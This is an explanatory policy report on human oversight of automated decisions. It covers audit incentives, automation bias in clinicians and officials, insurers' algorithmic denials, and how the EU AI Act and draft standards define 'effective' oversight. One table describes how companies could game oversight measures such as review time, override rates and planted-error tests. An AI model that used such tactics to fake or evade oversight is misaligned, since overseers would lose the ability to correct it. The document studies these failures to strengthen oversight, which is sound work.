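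Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements at the same factories showed that 59% exceeded it. 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

Auditors hired by the factories falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings across all pollutants, and the new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the factory was not paying them, so the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

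Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, so a test that only counted passes and failures would have missed most of the improvement.

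Duflo and colleagues changed several things together and cannot say how much each contributed. They suspect that some of the changes would fail alone. An auditor with a flat fee but no repeat measurements could take a bribe, and repeat measurements might do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, although its timing was not randomised. The researchers also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

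### Applying the Gujarat system to AI audits

New York could copy part of this system fairly easily. Employers could pay a set fee into a city fund, and the city could assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different ratios for the same software. But the impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so the city could at least require auditors to hand over their data, then recalculate a random 20% of the results.

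The larger obstacle is scope, because employers in New York can avoid the audit requirement. Gujarat's regulator decided which factories needed an audit, and could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit one. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost their utilities at least once for some violation. Some factories still submitted no audit, but those in the new system were about as likely to submit one as the rest. In New York, an employer that expected a stricter auditor could reduce the weight of its tool's score from 40% to 30%, or say that it had, and would then need no auditor.

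## What happens when a person reviews an automated decision

Rules on automated decisions in Europe, New York and California all give organisations a reason to put a person between the software and the decision. The cheapest way is to have an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. Lawmakers expect that employee to notice and correct mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly on doctors, students and people recruited online. Lawsuits against American health insurers are beginning to show how sign-off works in a large business.

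### Forty-one policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by software. Fourteen stress that an official may depart from the software's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green concluded that people usually can't do what any of these texts call for.

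Some reviewers trust the software too much. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others use poor judgment when they overrule it. In several parts of the United States, judges regularly rejected software's advice to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it, and explaining the software's reasoning can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

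Green's more serious criticism is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges remained free to disregard it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply. Reviewers also take the blame for failures. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

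Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. Agencies could produce these justifications as routinely as companies produce impact assessments, but the evidence about human review is harder to produce through paperwork alone because someone has to test the reviewers.

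Parts of Green's case are open to dispute. An evaluation Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the county screening tool's mistakes. Green also accepts that better design might help, for example by having reviewers make their own decision before they see the algorithm's. Later research has looked more closely at when a reviewer helps.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

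*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did somewhat worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, and the gap depended on the task and on which of the two was better at it.

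| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

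Oversight laws mostly call for the arrangement that did badly here, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. More than 95% of the systems worked this way. Organisations also tend to buy software that outperforms their staff, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2023. On average, having the AI explain its advice or state its confidence made no difference.

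Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which people got such feedback. In those conditions, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI gave explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No experiment varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

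If Berger and colleagues are right, many reviewers work in poor conditions for learning. A loan officer who upholds a refusal never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer who overturns a refusal may find out only years later, when the lesson is of little use. A bank could supply this feedback by mixing cases with known answers into officers' work and telling them afterwards how they did.

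### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues that nobody can see from outside whether a reviewer is able to override a system, and that procedure is "a poor proxy" for that ability. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 45.5% of clinicians' errors with AI help came from automation bias. The study's other results are more encouraging than this figure suggests.

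In the study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break between. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. With the AI, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the average reading time fell from 14 seconds to 9.4. Across 8,000 readings, 833 wrong diagnoses became right with the AI and 132 right ones became wrong. Those 132 were 45.5% of the 290 mistakes the clinicians made with the AI.

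The AI alone was right in about 91% of the readings, so here clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone. But they lost some independence, because on the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time unaided and 67% with its advice. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they think for themselves is a poor test.

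The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it misled more often than it helped would cut automation bias by 41.7%. In a later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding weak predictions helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing all predictions was preferable when the AI was better.

Reviewers did much worse in experiments that planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 experiment in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After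 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, or about 28 points on the three flawed cases if it arose entirely there. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, it was 82.3% and 45.5%.

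These experiments planted errors in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A more accurate system would mislead doctors less often, though they might also watch it less closely. In another experiment, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

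*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for deciding whether a debt-collection case meets the requirements for a judgment against a debtor who has not responded. With its help, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, their review time fell by more than a quarter, and they made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance owed. One likely reason is that the assistant cited passages in the file, so reviewers could quickly check its answer against a document, which a doctor facing a plausible diagnosis cannot do.

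### When a reviewer adds mistakes

The *EduPanel* figures help explain how careful people can make decisions worse. Suppose that 600 of the invented bank's 6,000 monthly refusals are wrong, and that an officer overturns 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. The officer corrects 264 wrong refusals but also approves 540 loans that the bank should have refused. Total mistakes rise from 600 to 876, even though the 13.4% override rate could suggest effective review.

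With these rates, review reduces the number of mistakes only if more than 18.5% of the system's refusals are wrong. As the system improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same becomes more likely to add more mistakes than they correct. This calculation illustrates Green's argument, but it counts a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious. If wrongly refusing someone is more than about twice as bad as wrongly lending to them, the officer still does more good than harm. Legislators who restrict automated refusals presumably care more about the person refused, so a fall in overall accuracy does not by itself show that review has failed.

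This defence does not apply to the American judges who overrode release recommendations. Their changes mostly put more people in jail, although the reviewer's discretion was supposed to protect defendants.

### Health insurers' denials

American health insurers have long had doctors approve denials of claims. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna answered that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. Patients whose claims are denied may still be billed for that treatment.

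Reviewers had a reason to agree with the system at issue in the largest lawsuit. The system, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. It was built by NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Potter is a former Cigna executive and a critic of the industry. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only guides care and does not make coverage decisions, much as British employers described their recruitment software as "decision support".

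Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The family's lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed such coverage denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. The 90% is not the algorithm's error rate, though people have quoted it as one. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed, and these results would be little evidence about the other 99,800 denials.

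Potter also gives broader figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned nearly one denial in ten, although some patients may have won by sending in new documents.

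No court has decided whether UnitedHealth's reviewers did their job. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrides several of the families' state-law claims, but he let others go ahead. The surviving contract claims concern only whether the company broke the terms of its own insurance documents, according to midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The families argue that those documents promised decisions by doctors and clinical staff. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. They include records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

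In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that courts may not award damages that would in effect change a price that a regulator has approved. The families objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year before (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, and Cigna were still fighting similar suits in late September.

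California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025, before these cases were resolved. Under the Act, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An insurer's AI may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, as nH Predict was accused of doing.

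The California act rules out denials that software makes without human review, but Cigna's denials already had a doctor's approval. A doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds cannot have considered a patient's history, so the same practice would break the law wherever it applied. A thirty-second review is harder to judge because the law sets no minimum time, and patients cannot tell from a denial letter how long the doctor took.

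### "Humanwashing"

Companies can advertise a human reviewer without showing that the reviewer does anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make products look greener than they are. The phrase suits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor data to an operator and receives motor instructions back. A lending or benefits system sends nothing comparable back to the source of its information, so an applicant learns almost nothing from the phrase about what the person sees or can change. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

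They also overstate one finding. They cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the losses in that analysis were relative to the AI working alone. People still did much better with a superior AI than without it (g = 0.74).

### Measures of a real review

*Beyond Automation* lists five things a clinician needs to supervise a system: knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. An inspector can check some of these more easily than others, and a company under inspection can improve its results on each one without improving the review.

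| Measure | What it can reveal | How a company could game it | A harder version to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals in batches | Leave files open, or have the software delay the "approve" button | Record which documents the reviewer opened, and total cases per day |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree | Set a quota, which reviewers fill with trivial changes | Re-examine a random sample of overrides and of approvals |
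| Planted errors | What share of mistakes reviewers catch | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn reviewers | Let an outsider choose the errors and the dates |
| Authority to refuse | Whether a reviewer may reject the output | Write the power into a policy and punish its use | Compare the pay and discipline of staff who disagree with those of staff who agree |

Review time is a good measure of oversight only at the extremes. The sports-medicine specialists in the knee study took 8.4 seconds per scan with AI help and were right 98.2% of the time, so a rule requiring a minute per scan would have wasted most of that minute. They were judging images, whereas a loan file or a medical history takes minutes to read.

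More time does not always make a review better either. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, and to concentrate on borderline grades. A regulator that counts only complete reviews would push them back to the method they had found ineffective.

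Testing reviewers with planted errors comes closest to measuring whether they protect anyone, but the result depends heavily on which errors the tester picks. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A bank that planted only glaring mistakes could therefore nearly double its score with the same officers. Small tests are also imprecise. If officers catch 22 of 50 planted refusals, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 58%. Repeating the test every month would narrow that range within a year, and 50 cases are less than 1% of the officers' workload.

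Authority is the hardest measure for outsiders to check, because policy and practice can differ so much. NaviHealth's staff could presumably recommend a longer stay than the algorithm did, and nothing in a patient's file would have shown that they risked discipline for doing so often. The risk became known only because internal documents reached reporters. The families' lawyers needed a court order to see the rest, which came more than two years after they sued.

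## "Effective" human oversight in the EU AI Act

Experiments with planted errors measure whether a reviewer reduces the harm a system does. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, calls for oversight with roughly that effect. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. People must be able to oversee these systems "effectively", and two private standards bodies are now working out what that requires.

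### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The measures must be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

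Like "appropriate" in the invented loan statute, "commensurate" ties the amount of oversight to what is at stake without giving a scale. The article is more specific about what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It lists five abilities, each of which a provider could document more easily than prove.

| What overseers must be able to do | Easy evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
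|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A manual and a training course | Whether they would notice an unfamiliar fault |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Whether they resist it |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation beside the score | Whether they draw the right conclusion from it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button | Whether managers penalise staff who press it |
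| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button | Whether anyone would press it in time |

Under the Act, overseers need only "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning of that kind did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians in the knee-scan study. The Act's recitals, which explain the articles, go further on control. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in the Polish legal publication *In Principle*, notes that recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

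Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities if it considers this disproportionate. The reviewers' independence matters more than their number. If each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches, two independent reviewers will both accept 9%, but if the second copies the first, they will still accept 30%.

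Article 26 binds the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the division of duties as design and information for providers and operation for deployers. Neither article explicitly requires that risk actually fall, only that the provider make effective oversight possible and the deployer appoint suitable people. The invented bank could buy a well-designed system and train its two officers thoroughly, yet still leave them 2.8 minutes per refusal. It would then break Article 26 only if a regulator decided that "necessary support" includes time.

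### Taking part and reducing risk

Human involvement is "meaningful" under data protection law if a person took a real part in the decision, while oversight is "effective" under the EU AI Act if it reduces risk, so an arrangement can meet either standard and fail the other.

| Arrangement | Meaningful involvement? | Effective oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Two loan officers click "uphold" on 6,000 refusals | No | No |
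| Officers judge every file, overturning 44% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the sound ones | Yes | Probably |
| Officers examine 300 refusals and suspend the system if they find a harmful pattern | Not for the other 5,700 | Possibly |
| Judges consider every defendant, but mostly override advice to release | Yes | No, if the aim is to protect defendants |

The officers in the second row add more mistakes than they correct, as the earlier calculation showed. But Article 14 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the new mistakes are bad loans, which mainly cost the bank. A regulator would therefore have to decide whose harm counts before it could say whether oversight worked.

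Some EU bodies still define oversight by human participation. *TechDispatch* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on automated decisions, describes it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A reviewer could meet that definition without preventing any harm.

The two words also have different legal consequences. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas a high-risk system must have human oversight because it is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the European Commission takes this view in its draft guidelines. Under the guidelines, connected systems would also be assessed as a whole, which should stop providers from splitting a decision among them, as SCHUFA and its lenders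 in effect did.

A system on the Act's list is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. However, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider makes the assessment itself and must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see them.

### How a standard gains legal force

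Since 1985, EU legislators have often written only the "essential requirements" for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI Act standards in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, logging, accuracy and human oversight. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

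When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication starts the presumption of conformity, which puts the burden of proof on the authorities. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that uses its own method must show that the method is good enough.

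So far the Official Journal refers to one AI Act standard, EN 18286, which describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, helped draft the standard, and its account in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on human oversight. But because the standard covers a provider's management system, the provider can hardly use it to claim that people can effectively oversee a particular product.

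The European Commission ruled out the easiest option, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies could already certify themselves against. It found that the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and had different objectives. In February 2025 a dozen officials also reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

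The same officials use a checklist that helps explain what a standard on oversight can contain. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should avoid interpreting the legal requirements, which is odd because the committee has to make "effective" concrete. Its requirements should concern the product, not an organisation's competence or resources.

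These criteria make sense for pressure valves, because a valve behaves much the same whoever owns it. But whether oversight works depends heavily on the overseers and their workload. The criteria therefore favour buttons, alerts and logs, which any laboratory can check, over staffing, which differs from one bank to the next. The ten subjects also leave out the deployer's duties in Article 26. The content of those duties will have to come from courts, regulators and the Commission's guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which do not carry a presumption of conformity.

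### The draft on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. It was open for public comment from August 7 to October 7, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN. CEN and CENELEC had apparently announced no result by early December. The responsible group within JTC 21 deals with "foundational and societal aspects". *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that funds standards experts, lists Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai of France as convenors and also names Eva Marečková of the Czech Republic as involved. The StandICT.eu entry describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

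DIN's published contents list shows the order in which a provider would work. The provider would first identify risk scenarios and a timeframe for reacting to them, then select from three kinds of measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Separate clauses cover overload, cases in which no human could intervene in real time, and limits on the remaining risk when the provider relies on the deployer's measures. Four more clauses, using the same verbs as Article 14, cover the functions an overseer needs to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state.

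Reaction time is the most promising of these ideas because it ties "commensurate" to something measurable. If a machine can injure someone within half a second of a fault, an alert to a supervisor is useless, and the provider must prevent the injury some other way. A bank that posts refusal letters the next morning has hours to correct a mistake, but that deadline covers the whole batch and does not determine how many minutes of review each file gets.

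The draft also provides for testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. The value of the test will depend on who takes it and whether it has a pass mark. The clauses on awareness and testing take up less than a page of the 29-page document, while the rules for remote biometric identification fill about two. The biometric rules include technical barriers against using an unreviewed match and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

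CEN and CENELEC may finish this standard without a second vote. They missed their August 2025 deadline, and in October their boards adopted exceptional measures to deliver the main AI standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21, which would finish the six most delayed drafts. Normally, national members comment and vote on a draft during the public enquiry, then vote again on the corrected text. Under the new measures, a draft that passes the first vote can go straight to publication, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the boards had also put on hold new proposals outside the Commission's request.

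If the human-oversight draft takes this route, providers could claim a presumption of conformity based on the bias test until a revision appears, even if a hospital pointed out in September 2026 that the test is too easy. The Commission could still refuse to publish the reference, or publish it with restrictions.

### Sixteen more months, or longer

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems on the Act's own list, such as those for hiring and credit, now have until December 2, 2027. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until August 2, 2028. The recitals give two main reasons, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and say that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

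The new schedule looks tight, judging by EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC were about to open that standard's public enquiry in October 2025, and it received its reference about a year later. At the same pace, a standard on human oversight whose enquiry opened in August 2026 would receive its reference in late summer 2027, only a few months before the first deadline.

The postponement also narrows the scope of the duty. A system that is on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the same exemption covers further units of the same type and model. If a vendor sold the invented bank its loan software in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, neither the vendor's duty under Article 14 nor the bank's under Article 26 would ever begin. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors now have a reason to launch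 before the deadline and to put off improvements after it.

Two other changes in the regulation affect oversight. Organisations need only take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff, and no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it or guarantee any level for an individual. This loosens the text of the law itself, although Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. The regulation also moves machinery out of the Act's direct reach, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

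### Who should write the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman about how JTC 21 works. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaigners concluded that the public should also know who writes the standards. They said that a few large companies dominated the work, and wanted the committee to publish its minutes, the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients.

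The European Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or employer without consent. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the court's reasoning about disclosure does not apply to drafts or minutes. This is a coherent reading of the rulings, but it means that the public gains a right to see the text only when it is too late to influence it. The public enquiry is the main exception, and the October 2025 measures can postpone the effect of comments made there.

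On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, which is some evidence against dominance by industry. But a head count does not show who writes the text, and "independent" experts may include consultants whose clients are unknown. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency on November 27, 2026.

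Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law built around softer technical standards, and think this threatens both its substance and its legitimacy. They also object that the Act treats AI systems as products instead of bureaucratic processes. This criticism applies especially well to oversight, since most of the failures in health insurers' reviews came from targets, workload and discipline, which inspecting the software would not have revealed. Kaminski and Selbst add that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, so an applicant whose case was badly overseen must rely mainly on other laws.

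Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that providers are already writing the standards themselves, because a provider has to certify its own system even if no standard exists. Its technical documentation then describes what it considers adequate human review, and when someone suffers harm, courts and regulators will turn to that documentation because they have nothing else. This is legal endogeneity, with technical documentation in place of grievance procedures. The essay cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. The tax administration's risk-scoring algorithm contributed to wrongful accusations against about 26,000 families, and no published error limit or standard for human review forced a correction.

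The postponement weakens this argument for now, because providers need not certify anything under the Act until December 2027. The argument would be strong again if the standard came late again. Others besides providers are also filling the gap. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations until the standards arrive, and an international committee has drafted guidance, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Still, a regulator judging a provider's file needs a measure that the provider did not choose, and neither document has the legal force of a harmonised standard.

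The case for leaving the work to experts is strong on technical questions. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical specialists and industry knowledge, and that the companies that will use a standard should help write it. Consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations also have representatives in JTC 21 and receive EU money for standards work. The small-business body leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after publication. If 27 national authorities worked alone, they would probably each interpret "effective" differently.

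Engineers are the right people to decide how fast an alert must reach a supervisor, but they have no special authority to decide how many people a system may wrongly refuse before its oversight counts as ineffective. Just Security raises the similar question of what a provider should do if the most accurate system is one that humans cannot effectively oversee. Article 15 requires accuracy and Article 14 requires oversight, and the Act leaves the conflict to be resolved in the standards.

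### Two definitions and a brain scan

Researchers have proposed definitions of effectiveness that do not depend on either committee or provider. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they recognise wrong outputs and override them. In synergy, people rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

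*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) focuses more on how to prove compliance. It contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist follows Article 14 item by item, which is simple but may show little about whether oversight works. An empirical test puts real overseers in front of the system and counts the errors they catch, but it is expensive and depends on the setting.

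Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a bleed. The software misses ten of them and raises 45 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Scans a radiologist reads | Missed bleeds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Radiologist checks only the scans the AI flags | 135 | 13 | 5 |
| Radiologist reads every scan and sees the AI's result | 1,000 | 7 | 22 |
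| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 12 | 30 |

Both arrangements that combine the AI with a radiologist could pass a checklist, because the radiologists are trained, understand the output, and can override the AI or switch it off. Yet in the second row, nobody looks at the 865 scans that the AI passed as clear, which include all ten bleeds it missed, and the radiologist wrongly dismisses three other bleeds.

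Judged by harm, whether the review in the second row is effective depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm. The review prevents 40 false alarms but causes three more missed bleeds. If a missed bleed is more than about 13 times as bad, as most patients would surely say, the review does more harm than good and counts as ineffective. Reading every scan reduces both kinds of error compared with the AI alone, so it is effective however the two errors are weighted. It also does better than the radiologist alone, which is synergy. But it takes more than seven times as many readings, so a hospital that can choose its own evidence has a strong incentive to prefer the checklist.

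Gaube and colleagues would add a second layer of oversight, in which someone reviews results over weeks and arranges changes to the system. This takes less work than reading every scan, but it is slow. A senior radiologist who reread 100 of the 865 unflagged scans would find about one missed bleed, far too few to tell an acceptable system from a bad one. Waiting for the AI to make 50 such mistakes would take 5,000 patients. Planting scans that the AI is known to get wrong would be quicker.

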